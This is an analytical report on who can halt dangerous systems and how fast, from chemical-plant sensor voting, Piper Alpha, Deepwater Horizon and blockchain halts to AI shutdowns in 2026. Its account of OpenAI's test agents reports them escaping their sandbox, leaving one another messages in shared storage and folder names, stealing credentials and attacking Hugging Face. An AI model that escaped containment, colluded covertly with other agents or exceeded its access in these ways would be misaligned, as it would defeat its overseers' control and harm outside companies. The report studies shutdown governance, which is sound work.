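Suppose a chemical plant shuts itself down when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. If it relies on a single pressure sensor, a fault in that sensor can prevent a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one, which engineers call a spurious trip. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and IEC 61511 for process plants, set reliability levels that such systems must meet. One way to meet them is to add sensors and combine their readings under a *k*-of-*n* voting rule, such as one-out-of-two or two-out-of-three.

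A sensor can be broken for months before anyone notices. Let *λ* be the rate at which a sensor develops hidden faults and *T* the time between tests. The chance that it has failed by time *t* after a test is about *λt*, which averages *λT*/2 over the interval. One-out-of-two voting fails only if both sensors have failed, which has a chance of about (*λt*)² and averages (*λT*)²/3. Two-out-of-two voting fails if either sensor has failed, so its average is about *λT*. Two-out-of-three voting fails if both sensors in any of the three possible pairs have failed, so its average is about (*λT*)².

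Operators notice a false alarm at once, so a faulty sensor affects the vote only for as long as the repair takes. If each sensor raises false alarms at a rate *s*, one-out-of-two voting, in which either sensor can trigger a shutdown, shuts the plant down unnecessarily at a rate of 2*s*. If two sensors must agree, an unnecessary shutdown requires another sensor to raise a false alarm during the time *R* it takes to repair the first, which happens far less often.

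The example in this table uses invented figures. Each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and raises a false alarm once in 10 years. Staff test each sensor once a year, and a repair takes 0.01 years, or about three and a half days.

| Voting rule | Chance of failing when needed | In the example | Rate of false shutdowns | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *λT*/2 | 1% | *s* | one in 10 years |
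| One out of two | (*λT*)²/3 | 0.013% | 2*s* | one in 5 years |
| Two out of two | *λT* | 2% | 2*s*²*R* | one in 5,000 years |
| Two out of three | (*λT*)² | 0.04% | 6*s*²*R* | one in 1,700 years |
| Two out of four | (*λT*)³ | 0.0008% | 12*s*²*R* | one in 830 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer necessary shutdowns than a single sensor and triggers fewer false ones, which helps explain its popularity. Two-out-of-two voting lets either sensor veto a shutdown, which doubles the chance of missing a necessary one compared with a single sensor. It can still make sense where a sudden shutdown is itself hazardous.

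Sensors, like overseers who share a dashboard, can fail together, for instance if the same technician calibrates all of them wrongly. The formulas leave this out, so engineers add an estimate of what share of faults will hit every sensor at once. If 5% of hidden faults do, the failure rate of every rule that can survive one broken sensor rises by 0.05 percentage points, which is more than the 0.04% they give for two-out-of-three voting. A fourth sensor of the same make then helps very little.

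### Why a reactor also has a button

Many nuclear reactors have four separate channels to measure each important quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water, and shut down when any two of them detect a problem. The fourth channel lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing. If they bypass the channel being tested, two of the other three must detect a problem to shut down the reactor. If they set it to vote for a shutdown, only one of the others must. Engineers can therefore choose how to count an absent voter, which few committees do.

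A common reactor design stops by default. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction within seconds. But the core keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of its full-power output, and it will melt if the cooling fails. Perez distinguishes the sequenced shutdown of a process plant from the simple stop of an escalator, and a reactor also needs a sequence.

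Operators can usually trip a reactor by hand too. IEEE 603, an American standard for nuclear safety systems, requires the control room to have manual controls that start the same protective actions as the automatic system and depend on as little equipment as possible. Automatic channels measure only the quantities that a designer thought of, but an operator may smell smoke or notice that two instruments can't both be right.

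A manual control can also get around a fault in the automatic one. On 25 February 1983, the automatic system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey correctly signalled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stuck. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The manual control worked because it also used a second mechanism in the breakers, which the automatic signal did not reach. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment.

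The reactor therefore stops if two of four channels signal a shutdown or if one operator orders it. Restarting is harder by design. Under IEEE 603, a protective action must run to completion once it has begun, and returning the safety system to normal takes a separate, deliberate act. Operators can still do harm after the reactor stops. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped within seconds, but operators misread how much water it held and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The power to stop a reactor is safer than the power to overrule its safety system, even when the same person holds both.

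### Piper Alpha

An emergency stop only shuts down the equipment it controls. On the night of 6 July 1988, leaking fuel exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. The control room operator pressed the emergency stop immediately, without asking anyone, and Piper's production ended. But two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil to shore through a pipeline that joined Piper's.

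According to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), the emergency valve on Piper's export line appears not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other platforms took the easier route back onto Piper. It spilled from a broken pipe and burned beneath the gas lines until they burst one after another. The disaster killed 167 people.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 22.00 | First explosion on Piper |
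| 22.04 | Piper's first distress call |
| About 22.20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts; the managers of Claymore and Tartan already know of the fire |
| About 22.40 | Tartan starts to shut down its oil production |
| About 22.50 | A second gas line bursts |
| About 23.00 | Claymore starts to shut down its oil production |
| About 23.20 | The gas line to Claymore bursts |

On paper, the managers of Claymore and Tartan could stop production without anyone's consent. British law had required a registered manager in charge of every offshore installation since 1971, after an inquiry into an earlier disaster called for someone with unquestioned authority on board. But both managers waited for orders from shore. The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 The Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that Claymore's manager did not have permission from Occidental's control centre to stop, while Tartan's manager,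 whose platform belonged to Texaco, was following a superior's direction. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha* reports that the crews did not believe they had the authority to shut off production, although they could see Piper burning.

Macleod and Richardson blame the delay on lost communications, since the first explosions cut Piper off from its neighbours. Both explanations can be true of different parts of the hour. Poor communications may explain up to 20 minutes, until the managers knew about the fire, but they don't easily explain the next 20 minutes on Tartan or the next 40 on Claymore. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found the two managers ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. A manager who has never considered one may ask for permission simply because he doesn't know what else to do.

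Whether the wait for permission caused deaths is less clear. Macleod and Richardson think an earlier stop to the oil would probably have made a difference, but they say Piper was doomed once the first gas line burst, at about 22.20. To save the platform, the managers would have had to stop the oil almost as soon as they heard about the fire. Stopping it at 22.20 instead of 22.40 or 23.00 might have given the men sheltering on board more time, but nobody can know how much. Releasing the gas from the pipelines would almost certainly have been too slow, whoever ordered it.

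The cost of stopping production made the managers' decision harder. The Maritime Executive attributes the need for permission to this cost, because restarting would have taken several days. The same pressure existed before the first explosion. One of the pumps that returned liquid fuel to the oil line had failed, and Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* notes that all three platforms would have had to shut down without these pumps. Investigators believe that operators then tried to start the standby pump, not knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve.

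Piper's crew had also weakened an automatic defence to avoid false activations. The platform's fire pumps drew in seawater and could injure a nearby diver, so the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were working, which was most of the time. Other platforms did this only when a diver was close to an intake. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept everyone away from the pumps, and none of the platform's own water reached the fire.

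*Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) describes another connection that a single button could fail to shut off. Gas from the Tartan platform crossed Piper on its way to a third platform, independently of Piper's own processing. Separate buttons controlled some of the gas lines, and nobody pressed them, although the loss of power probably closed the valves.

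Feldgoise and colleagues say that in an AI emergency, officials should ask who owns the means to interrupt the system and how to contact them. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, the radio room was knocked out within minutes, and another company owned one of the connected platforms. A standing order to stop pumping whenever a connected platform was on fire or could not be reached would have removed the need for a call. It would also have caused some unnecessary stops, each lasting days.

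### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a rig owned by Transocean, which BP had hired to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the deck and exploded, killing eleven people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew's last resort was an emergency disconnect, which was meant to cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig. The two people who might have ordered the disconnect were both on the rig.

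The US Coast Guard's investigation found that the rig had two commanders. An installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. A clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, had permitted this arrangement. When the explosions began, authority did not pass immediately to the captain, who asked the manager for permission to disconnect. The Coast Guard concluded that this confusion may have affected the decision to disconnect.

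The rule let the captain act alone in an emergency but did not say who decided whether there was one. He behaved as if he needed someone else's consent. The first explosion came at about 21:49, and the supervisor responsible for the subsea equipment pressed the disconnect button at about 21:56. Witnesses disagreed about who had authorised the supervisor and whether he had waited for an answer, so it is impossible to say how much of those seven minutes was spent settling who had authority.

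The button did not release the rig. Investigators think the explosions had probably already damaged the cables to the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed. If so, the button would also have failed for a captain with undisputed command who pressed it at 21:50. The last useful chance came before the explosions, when drilling mud began to pour onto the rig at some point after 21:40. The drill crew responded by closing valves, a less drastic step that did not stop the flow in time.

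The Deepwater Horizon had an automatic backup that should have cut the pipe without anyone's permission once the rig lost contact with the blowout preventer. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the backup probably did operate on the night of the blowout, but the pipe had bent out of line and the blades could not seal the well. Divided command was a defect on the rig, but there is only weak evidence that it made the disaster worse.

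The rig's general alarm had a similar weakness to Piper's fire pumps. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that the crew had turned off the alarm's automatic trigger so that false alarms would not wake people at night. Someone on the bridge therefore had to decide to sound it.

Vague instructions can also delay a disconnection. The Press and Journal's *North Sea rig firm failed to act swiftly after Storm Babet warnings* describes a British regulator's findings about another rig, the Stena Spey, in 2023. Forecasts from as early as 15 October indicated that the weather would probably exceed the rig's limits on the 19th, but the crew did not detach it from its well in time. The written procedures called for a "timely decision" but did not fully specify the limits for safe operation. Even a person with sole authority to disconnect the rig would have had to guess when to do so.

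Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon are well documented because they went wrong, and disasters alone can't reveal how often a rule fails. Suppose that 1,000 platforms let their managers stop production alone, 9,000 require a call to shore, and each platform has one emergency. If managers acting alone miss 1% of emergencies and those who must call miss 0.5%, there will be 10 disasters under the first rule and 45 under the second. Someone who read only the accident reports would conclude that requiring a call is the worse rule, although it is half as likely to fail. To compare the rules, an investigator would also need to know how many emergencies ended well, and few industries keep that count.

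### A week to repair Compound

A blockchain is a shared record of payments that many computers keep in agreement. Programs that run on it can hold and pay out money automatically. Their approval rules are in public code and every transaction has a timestamp, so outsiders can reconstruct a delay in more detail than on an oil rig. However, the famous cases are again mostly the ones that went wrong.

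Compound is a lending service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. It rewards users with COMP tokens, which also give holders votes on changes to the program. On 29 September 2021, an update that the voters had approved took effect and, because of an error, began to offer some users far too many tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, soon announced that no one could switch off the payments and that any change to the program required a seven-day process.

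That week consisted of two days for review, three for voting and two more before an approved change could take effect. The process is useful because it gives users time to inspect a change and withdraw their money if they think it is dishonest. But most of the delay did not depend on how many people had to agree. If every holder of COMP had supported a repair within the first hour, they would still have had to wait. Review did not guarantee quality either, since the faulty update had been through the same process.

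Compound did have a faster control. A small group of guardians could pause certain activities, such as new borrowing, but not the COMP payments, which were where this error occurred.

Leshner first estimated that at most about 280,000 tokens were at risk, worth roughly $90 million at the time. On 3 October, someone used a function open to anyone to move about 200,000 more tokens, worth more than $60 million, into the faulty part of the program. For several days, any single user could make the problem worse, and nobody could stop it. Developers worked on repairs while Leshner asked the recipients to return the tokens, offering to let them keep a tenth. Some returned them, so the final loss was smaller than the amount at risk.

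### A few hours to stop BNB Chain

The operators of BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, stopped the whole network within hours of an attack on 6 October 2022. The attacker exploited a flaw in a bridge, a program that moves tokens between blockchains, and used forged proofs of deposit to obtain two million tokens worth about $570 million. The bridge paid out half of the tokens at about 18:30 UTC and the rest at about 20:45.

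BNB Chain relies on validators, whose computers take turns adding new transactions to the record. There were 26 active validators at the time, and the network stalls if roughly half of them stop. BNB Chain says that its staff contacted the validators one by one and that the spread of time zones delayed the shutdown. The network stopped a little after 22:00, less than four hours after the first payment by most estimates and less than two after the second.

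How the staff contacted the validators may have mattered more than how many they needed. If each validator takes 20 minutes to answer on average, as in the earlier examples, messaging all 26 at once would get 13 answers in about 13 minutes, while contacting them one at a time and waiting for each reply would take over four hours. The real delay also included the time it took to notice the theft, which the payment timestamps can't show.

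The attacker used those hours to borrow other currencies against the stolen tokens and move the borrowed currencies to other blockchains. BNB Chain estimated that $100 million to $110 million left the network before the halt, a little under a fifth of what the attacker obtained. The halt trapped most of the rest. If BNB Chain had needed a week to stop, as Compound did to change its payments, the attacker could probably have taken much more.

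The two cases differed in more than their approval rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of those rules. Compound had a faulty program paying out a limited pool of tokens, while BNB Chain had a thief trying to get away. A halt at Compound would have had to stop only one set of payments, but BNB Chain's validators froze everyone's transactions, including those of people who had never used the bridge. The freeze lasted about eight hours, until the validators had installed an update and restarted the network the next morning. A few dozen operators who can freeze a network to stop a theft can also freeze it by mistake, or because a government or a blackmailer tells them to.

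## How have AI systems been stopped so far, and what held the stops up?

AI companies, unlike blockchains, don't publish a timestamp for every event, so outsiders usually have to rely on what a company says after an emergency halt. Two halts in 2026 are better documented than most. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its models, and in July OpenAI shut down agents that had broken into another company's computers. The published times allow estimates of how long some of the five stages took (detecting the danger, verifying it, deciding, carrying out the halt and confirming it).

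### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable had extra filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

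According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. That was the time allowed, and the statement doesn't give a finishing time because Anthropic issued it while still removing access. Even so, carrying out the halt seems to have taken hours at most.

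The earlier stages are harder to time because they took place inside the government. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's filters. If someone found it after the release, detecting the problem, verifying it and deciding what to do took at most three days in total. But the government had helped test the filters in the weeks before the release, so officials may have known of a weakness sooner.

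No one delayed this halt by refusing to cooperate, although Anthropic strongly disagreed with it. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The government needed Anthropic's cooperation because the company controlled the switch, but the order was legally binding, and Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards. If the halt had required both parties to consent freely, the models would probably have stayed online.

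If Anthropic was right about the evidence, this was a fast false stop. That is difficult to judge because the government has not published the order and Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger. Either way, the halt was broader than the government had asked for. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking their users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic cut off only the people the order named.

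The restart took much longer than the halt. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass, the government checked it, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, or about 300 times the reported 90 minutes. Some of that time went on engineering, so not all of the delay came from waiting for the government's consent. But Anthropic wanted to restore access as soon as possible and could not do it alone. The government could order the halt by itself and, in effect, veto the restart.

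### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test and ran the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped and looked for material related to their test problems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Perez, citing later investigations, says about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and 700 of them joined the attack.

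OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, with a detailed timeline. The times below are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplies them with software packages; an internal team notices some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that stopping the test is not required |
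| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
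| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

Hugging Face acted first. The Record reports that the company announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing who was responsible, and had told law enforcement. It could cancel stolen passwords and repair its own systems without knowing whose agents they were, but it could not switch the agents off because they were running at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents there were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

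OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately.

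Detection took longest. The agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert came on 19 July. Verifying the alert and deciding to stop the tests together took at most five and a half hours. Even if OpenAI's staff had spent all of those hours waiting for consent, removing the wait would have shortened the time from escape to halt by only about 2%.

During those hours, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a protected store at OpenAI and gained full control of one of the machines their sandbox ran on. They solved the test problem at 17:34, three minutes before OpenAI began to stop the tests. An automatic halt at the first alert would have prevented most of this. It would also have caused false stops, because the alert was for unusual requests to an identity system, which can have an innocent explanation.

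Confirming the halt took about ten days. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was off. OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the model to 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that few people had been using. Most of the danger had probably passed by 20 July, when OpenAI blocked the test entirely. But things that agents leave behind can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found a digital signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to make themselves administrators.

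### The decision not to stop

The decision most likely to have been slow came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff had worked out that agents were using Artifactory to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network, but they still advised against stopping the test. OpenAI does not mention anyone asking for a halt and being refused. Its account suggests that a small group of people understood much of what was happening but underestimated how serious it was. One person deciding alone with the same view would have made the same mistake.

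OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July. Early the next day, a rebuilt version came into use without the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. The first recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed soon after noon. Thirty-five hours later, an agent reached one by another route.

The leaders responsible for incident response had let the tests resume without knowing how much the agents were cooperating. An internal team had seen the message board in late May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders did not yet understand its significance. Several groups each knew part of the story, and the people who needed all of it didn't have it. This is a weakness of shared responsibility that is unrelated to consent. Requiring an explanation of how the agents escaped before anyone could restart a test might have helped more than a faster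 way to stop it.

An earlier halt might not have been enough either. OpenAI notes that the research model's agents had trained while the message board and the internet access existed. Stopping one test on 27 June would not have stopped the training, and the model might still have learned to look for such openings.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has not said when anyone first asked for a halt or when the last required consent arrived, so outsiders can't rule out that a veto caused a delay.

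OpenAI's account warrants some caution, because a company may find it less embarrassing to admit that its monitoring failed than that a manager overruled an engineer. Two outside groups that OpenAI brought in, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour, so the account of staff decisions comes from OpenAI alone. The company has also promised to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that its staff did not always know.

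### A catalogue of 1,213 incidents

Two halts are too few to show a pattern. Perez looked for one in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms that goes back to 2003. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents under fixed instructions. He settled their disagreements by a set procedure and decided some of the hardest cases himself. After removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, he had 1,213 left.

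In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system, but Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and then continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop. A fatal crash that year, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, also counts because the harm was over almost at once. The 80% therefore includes many accidents that happened too quickly for a committee to meet and prevent them, as well as dangerous systems that people left running.

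Institutions ended most of the 241 incidents in which an AI system was stopped. Companies and other private bodies ended 76 by their own decision, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist messages. Government agencies ended 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A technical cutoff inside the system ended the other 32.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. He found that all of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340 incidents somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632 nobody had the means, because the necessary legal authority (506 incidents) or technology (126) did not exist. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again. Researchers and defendants challenged its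 accuracy for years, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it.

Most of these failures came from a lack of authority to stop the system rather than from a veto. In the 506 cases, nobody clearly had that authority, so giving it to someone would have helped. A veto might explain some of the 340 cases in which an available stop went unused, but so might hesitation or ignorance, and Perez's categories do not distinguish between them. The categories also do not show how long a stop took once someone had proposed it. The study is therefore better evidence about whether anyone could stop a system than about how quickly several people agreed to stop it.

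The pattern depends on the kind of system. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, as a self-driving car does.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Stop possible but legal authority missing | Stop possible but technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only produces an output | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
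| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems. Similarly, where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was missing in only 20% of cases of physical harm, compared with 92% of cases of economic harm. The figure of 506 mainly covers deepfakes, fraud and unfair scoring. Officials trying to prevent another attack like the one in July should give more weight to the 30 agentic cases, though these are a mix of 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. July's attack is not among them, because Perez used the database as it stood in May 2026.

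Agentic systems were also stopped more often than the others. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. He found only two systems that seemed to resist a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. The other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

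The study has other weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, and a halt that prevents any harm is unlikely to make the news, so the true share of successful stops may be higher. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on whether and how the system was stopped, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, he changed their answers for five.

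The split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on how Perez classified fake images and similar content. He called this a legal gap because he judged that the main thing missing was a duty and a remedy that worked across borders. But he also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content beforehand, which a reader could reasonably call a technical gap. In the most extreme case, moving all 236 informational harms from the legal column to the technical one would reduce the share missing legal authority from 80% to 43%. That correction is probably too large, but it shows that the majority for missing legal authority is not secure.

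### Six places to stop an agent

Where technology was missing, more than one kind of switch might have helped. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. Different companies often control these places, as the distinction between the model and its program suggests.

| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that provides the model | Instructions it has already issued may still go through |
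| The connections to tools and services | The business using the agent | The program may try again or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or a cloud company | Someone or something may start the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The company that provides the model | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Existing export controls govern who may buy chips, not who may run them |
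| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Investigators may lose records they need |

Halting the agent at any of these sites does not undo what it has already done elsewhere, such as making payments or sending messages. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of a stop. They also slow the last stage of a halt, because someone has to search other people's systems for whatever the agent left there.

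His list leaves out the channel through which agents communicate, which responders also targeted in the July attack. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had been using as a message board. When hundreds of agents are working together, cutting off communication may disrupt all of them before responders have found each one. But OpenAI had removed the first message board when it rebuilt Artifactory, and within days agents had made another by writing messages into folder names.

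Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, use the term *intervention owner* for whoever has technical control of a switch and can carry out a shutdown order. They point out that the owner may not be the developer of the AI system. Some owners can choose how much to switch off. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. An owner may hesitate longer if the only available switch would also cut off customers who have nothing to do with the incident.

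### When no one can stop the whole system

Having several owners can make a halt faster or slower, depending on how complete it needs to be. Suppose an agent is sending fraudulent payments. One company runs the model, another runs the agent's program, and a bank holds the account. Any of the three can prevent the next payment. If each takes 20 minutes to respond on average, as in the earlier examples, the first will act after about 7 minutes. If each has a 10% chance of failing to act, all three will fail 0.1% of the time.

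If the aim is to make sure that the agent has stopped completely, with no copy of its program running, no orders in the queue and no way to use the account, all three companies must act. The average wait then rises to about 37 minutes, and the chance that at least one company fails to act is 27%. Each company can halt the payments alone, but each also has an unwritten veto over a complete shutdown.

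Feldgoise and colleagues' examples fit this distinction. They suggest that blocking a criminal's internet address, withdrawing his access to the model or disconnecting the chips could each stop him from misusing a commercial AI model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its developer's control without the developer noticing may require a combination of broader measures and more coordination. The second kind of emergency is more dangerous and also requires more owners to act.

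The agents that attacked Hugging Face were close to the second kind. They had installed a small program on Hugging Face's computers that checked for new commands every five seconds. They also ran code in a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company. If OpenAI had stopped its models on 12 July, it would have cut off the commands, but the programs would have remained on machines it did not control. Hugging Face could remove the programs from its own machines but could not stop the agents from trying again. A complete halt required both companies to act, and for several days neither knew the other was involved.

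OpenAI therefore had an unwritten veto over ending the attack at its source, and it exercised that veto without knowing that anyone needed its consent. A written approval rule at least names the people to call, but when the veto comes from control of a computer, someone must first find out whose computer it is. The delay therefore begins in the verification stage, before anyone has asked for a decision.

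Perez cites Conficker as a precedent for this problem. Conficker was a malicious program that began to spread in November 2008. Infected computers looked for instructions at a changing list of internet addresses, so defenders tried to register or block the addresses before its creators could use them. No single organisation controlled all the addresses. Antivirus companies, service providers, and the registries and registrars that manage internet names joined the effort, which became known as the Conficker Working Group.

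Nobody in the group could give orders to the others. Perez quotes a participant who told a later review that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Each registry had a veto over its own share of the addresses. The members had good reason to cooperate, since hardly anyone gains from a worm except the people who wrote it. The owners of an AI system's stop sites may have less reason to. A cloud company that shut down a customer's agents would lose revenue and might face a lawsuit if the alarm proved false.

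Conficker is better evidence that such vetoes exist than that they cause long delays. Perez doesn't report how long any member took to agree. Also, a campaign against a worm lasts months, while an AI agent can do its damage within hours. Perez fears that voluntary cooperation will be even less reliable for AI because so many firms and governments are involved. He found no law in force that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

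A government can remove an owner's veto by making compliance compulsory, as one did with Anthropic in June. The order worked quickly partly because one company controlled access to both models and everybody knew which one. In July, an official with the same power would have had nobody to send the order to until the 20th, when OpenAI found the stolen credentials among its agents' files.

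## Who could order a halt under existing and proposed laws?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models, because no American law gave officials a power designed to stop a running AI system. A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Perez notes that the order assigned security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge, and that none of the five took part in the halt. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed emergency powers, and several other governments already have some. How fast these powers work depends on whose consent officials need, whom they only have to consult, and whether a company can suspend an order by challenging it.

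### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still with a subcommittee in early October, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model from answering, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Any measure ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident.

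The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include some events that hurt nobody, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down or hiding its abilities from a monitor. The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It covers only companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

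Lawyers could dispute whether the bill applied to an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. An incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test but had escaped from their sandbox, and the unreleased research model behind some of them might not be a covered system. The Secretary could add unreleased models by regulation, because the bill lets the department update which companies and systems it covers, but the department can't change the definition of an incident. A cautious Secretary might therefore wait for legal advice before signing an order.

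According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would have to carry out the order itself because the department would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check.

A company that refused to halt its system could be fined up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the system brought in $20 billion a year, the company would earn about $55 million for each day it kept the system running. The government could also go to court to force the company to comply. Until a court acted, the company could in effect veto the halt, although Anthropic's compliance in June suggests that open defiance is unlikely.

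The longest delay may come before anyone in government knows something is wrong. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. If it used all 15 and the Secretary then spent an hour consulting colleagues, the consultation would be less than 0.3% of the total time.

### Consent, consultation and later review

Suppose the Secretary has decided to order a halt and messages the other two officials, who each take 20 minutes to answer on average, as in the earlier examples. If both had to consent, waiting for their answers would add 30 minutes on average, and more than an hour about one time in ten. If each recognises 90% of real emergencies, independently of the other, at least one would refuse in 19% of real emergencies. A Secretary who only has to consult them can limit the delay to ten minutes by setting a deadline for their views, and neither official can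 block the halt.

The drawback is that both officials would answer within ten minutes only 15% of the time, so the Secretary would usually act without hearing from at least one of them. The bill also sets no deadline for their answers, so a Secretary who feared that a court might strike down an order for inadequate consultation could wait for both replies. Consultation would then take as long as getting their consent. Letting the Secretary act after a fixed deadline would remove that reason to wait.

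The president may have more influence than either official. The bill gives the president no role, but the president can dismiss the Secretary and so could informally block an order.

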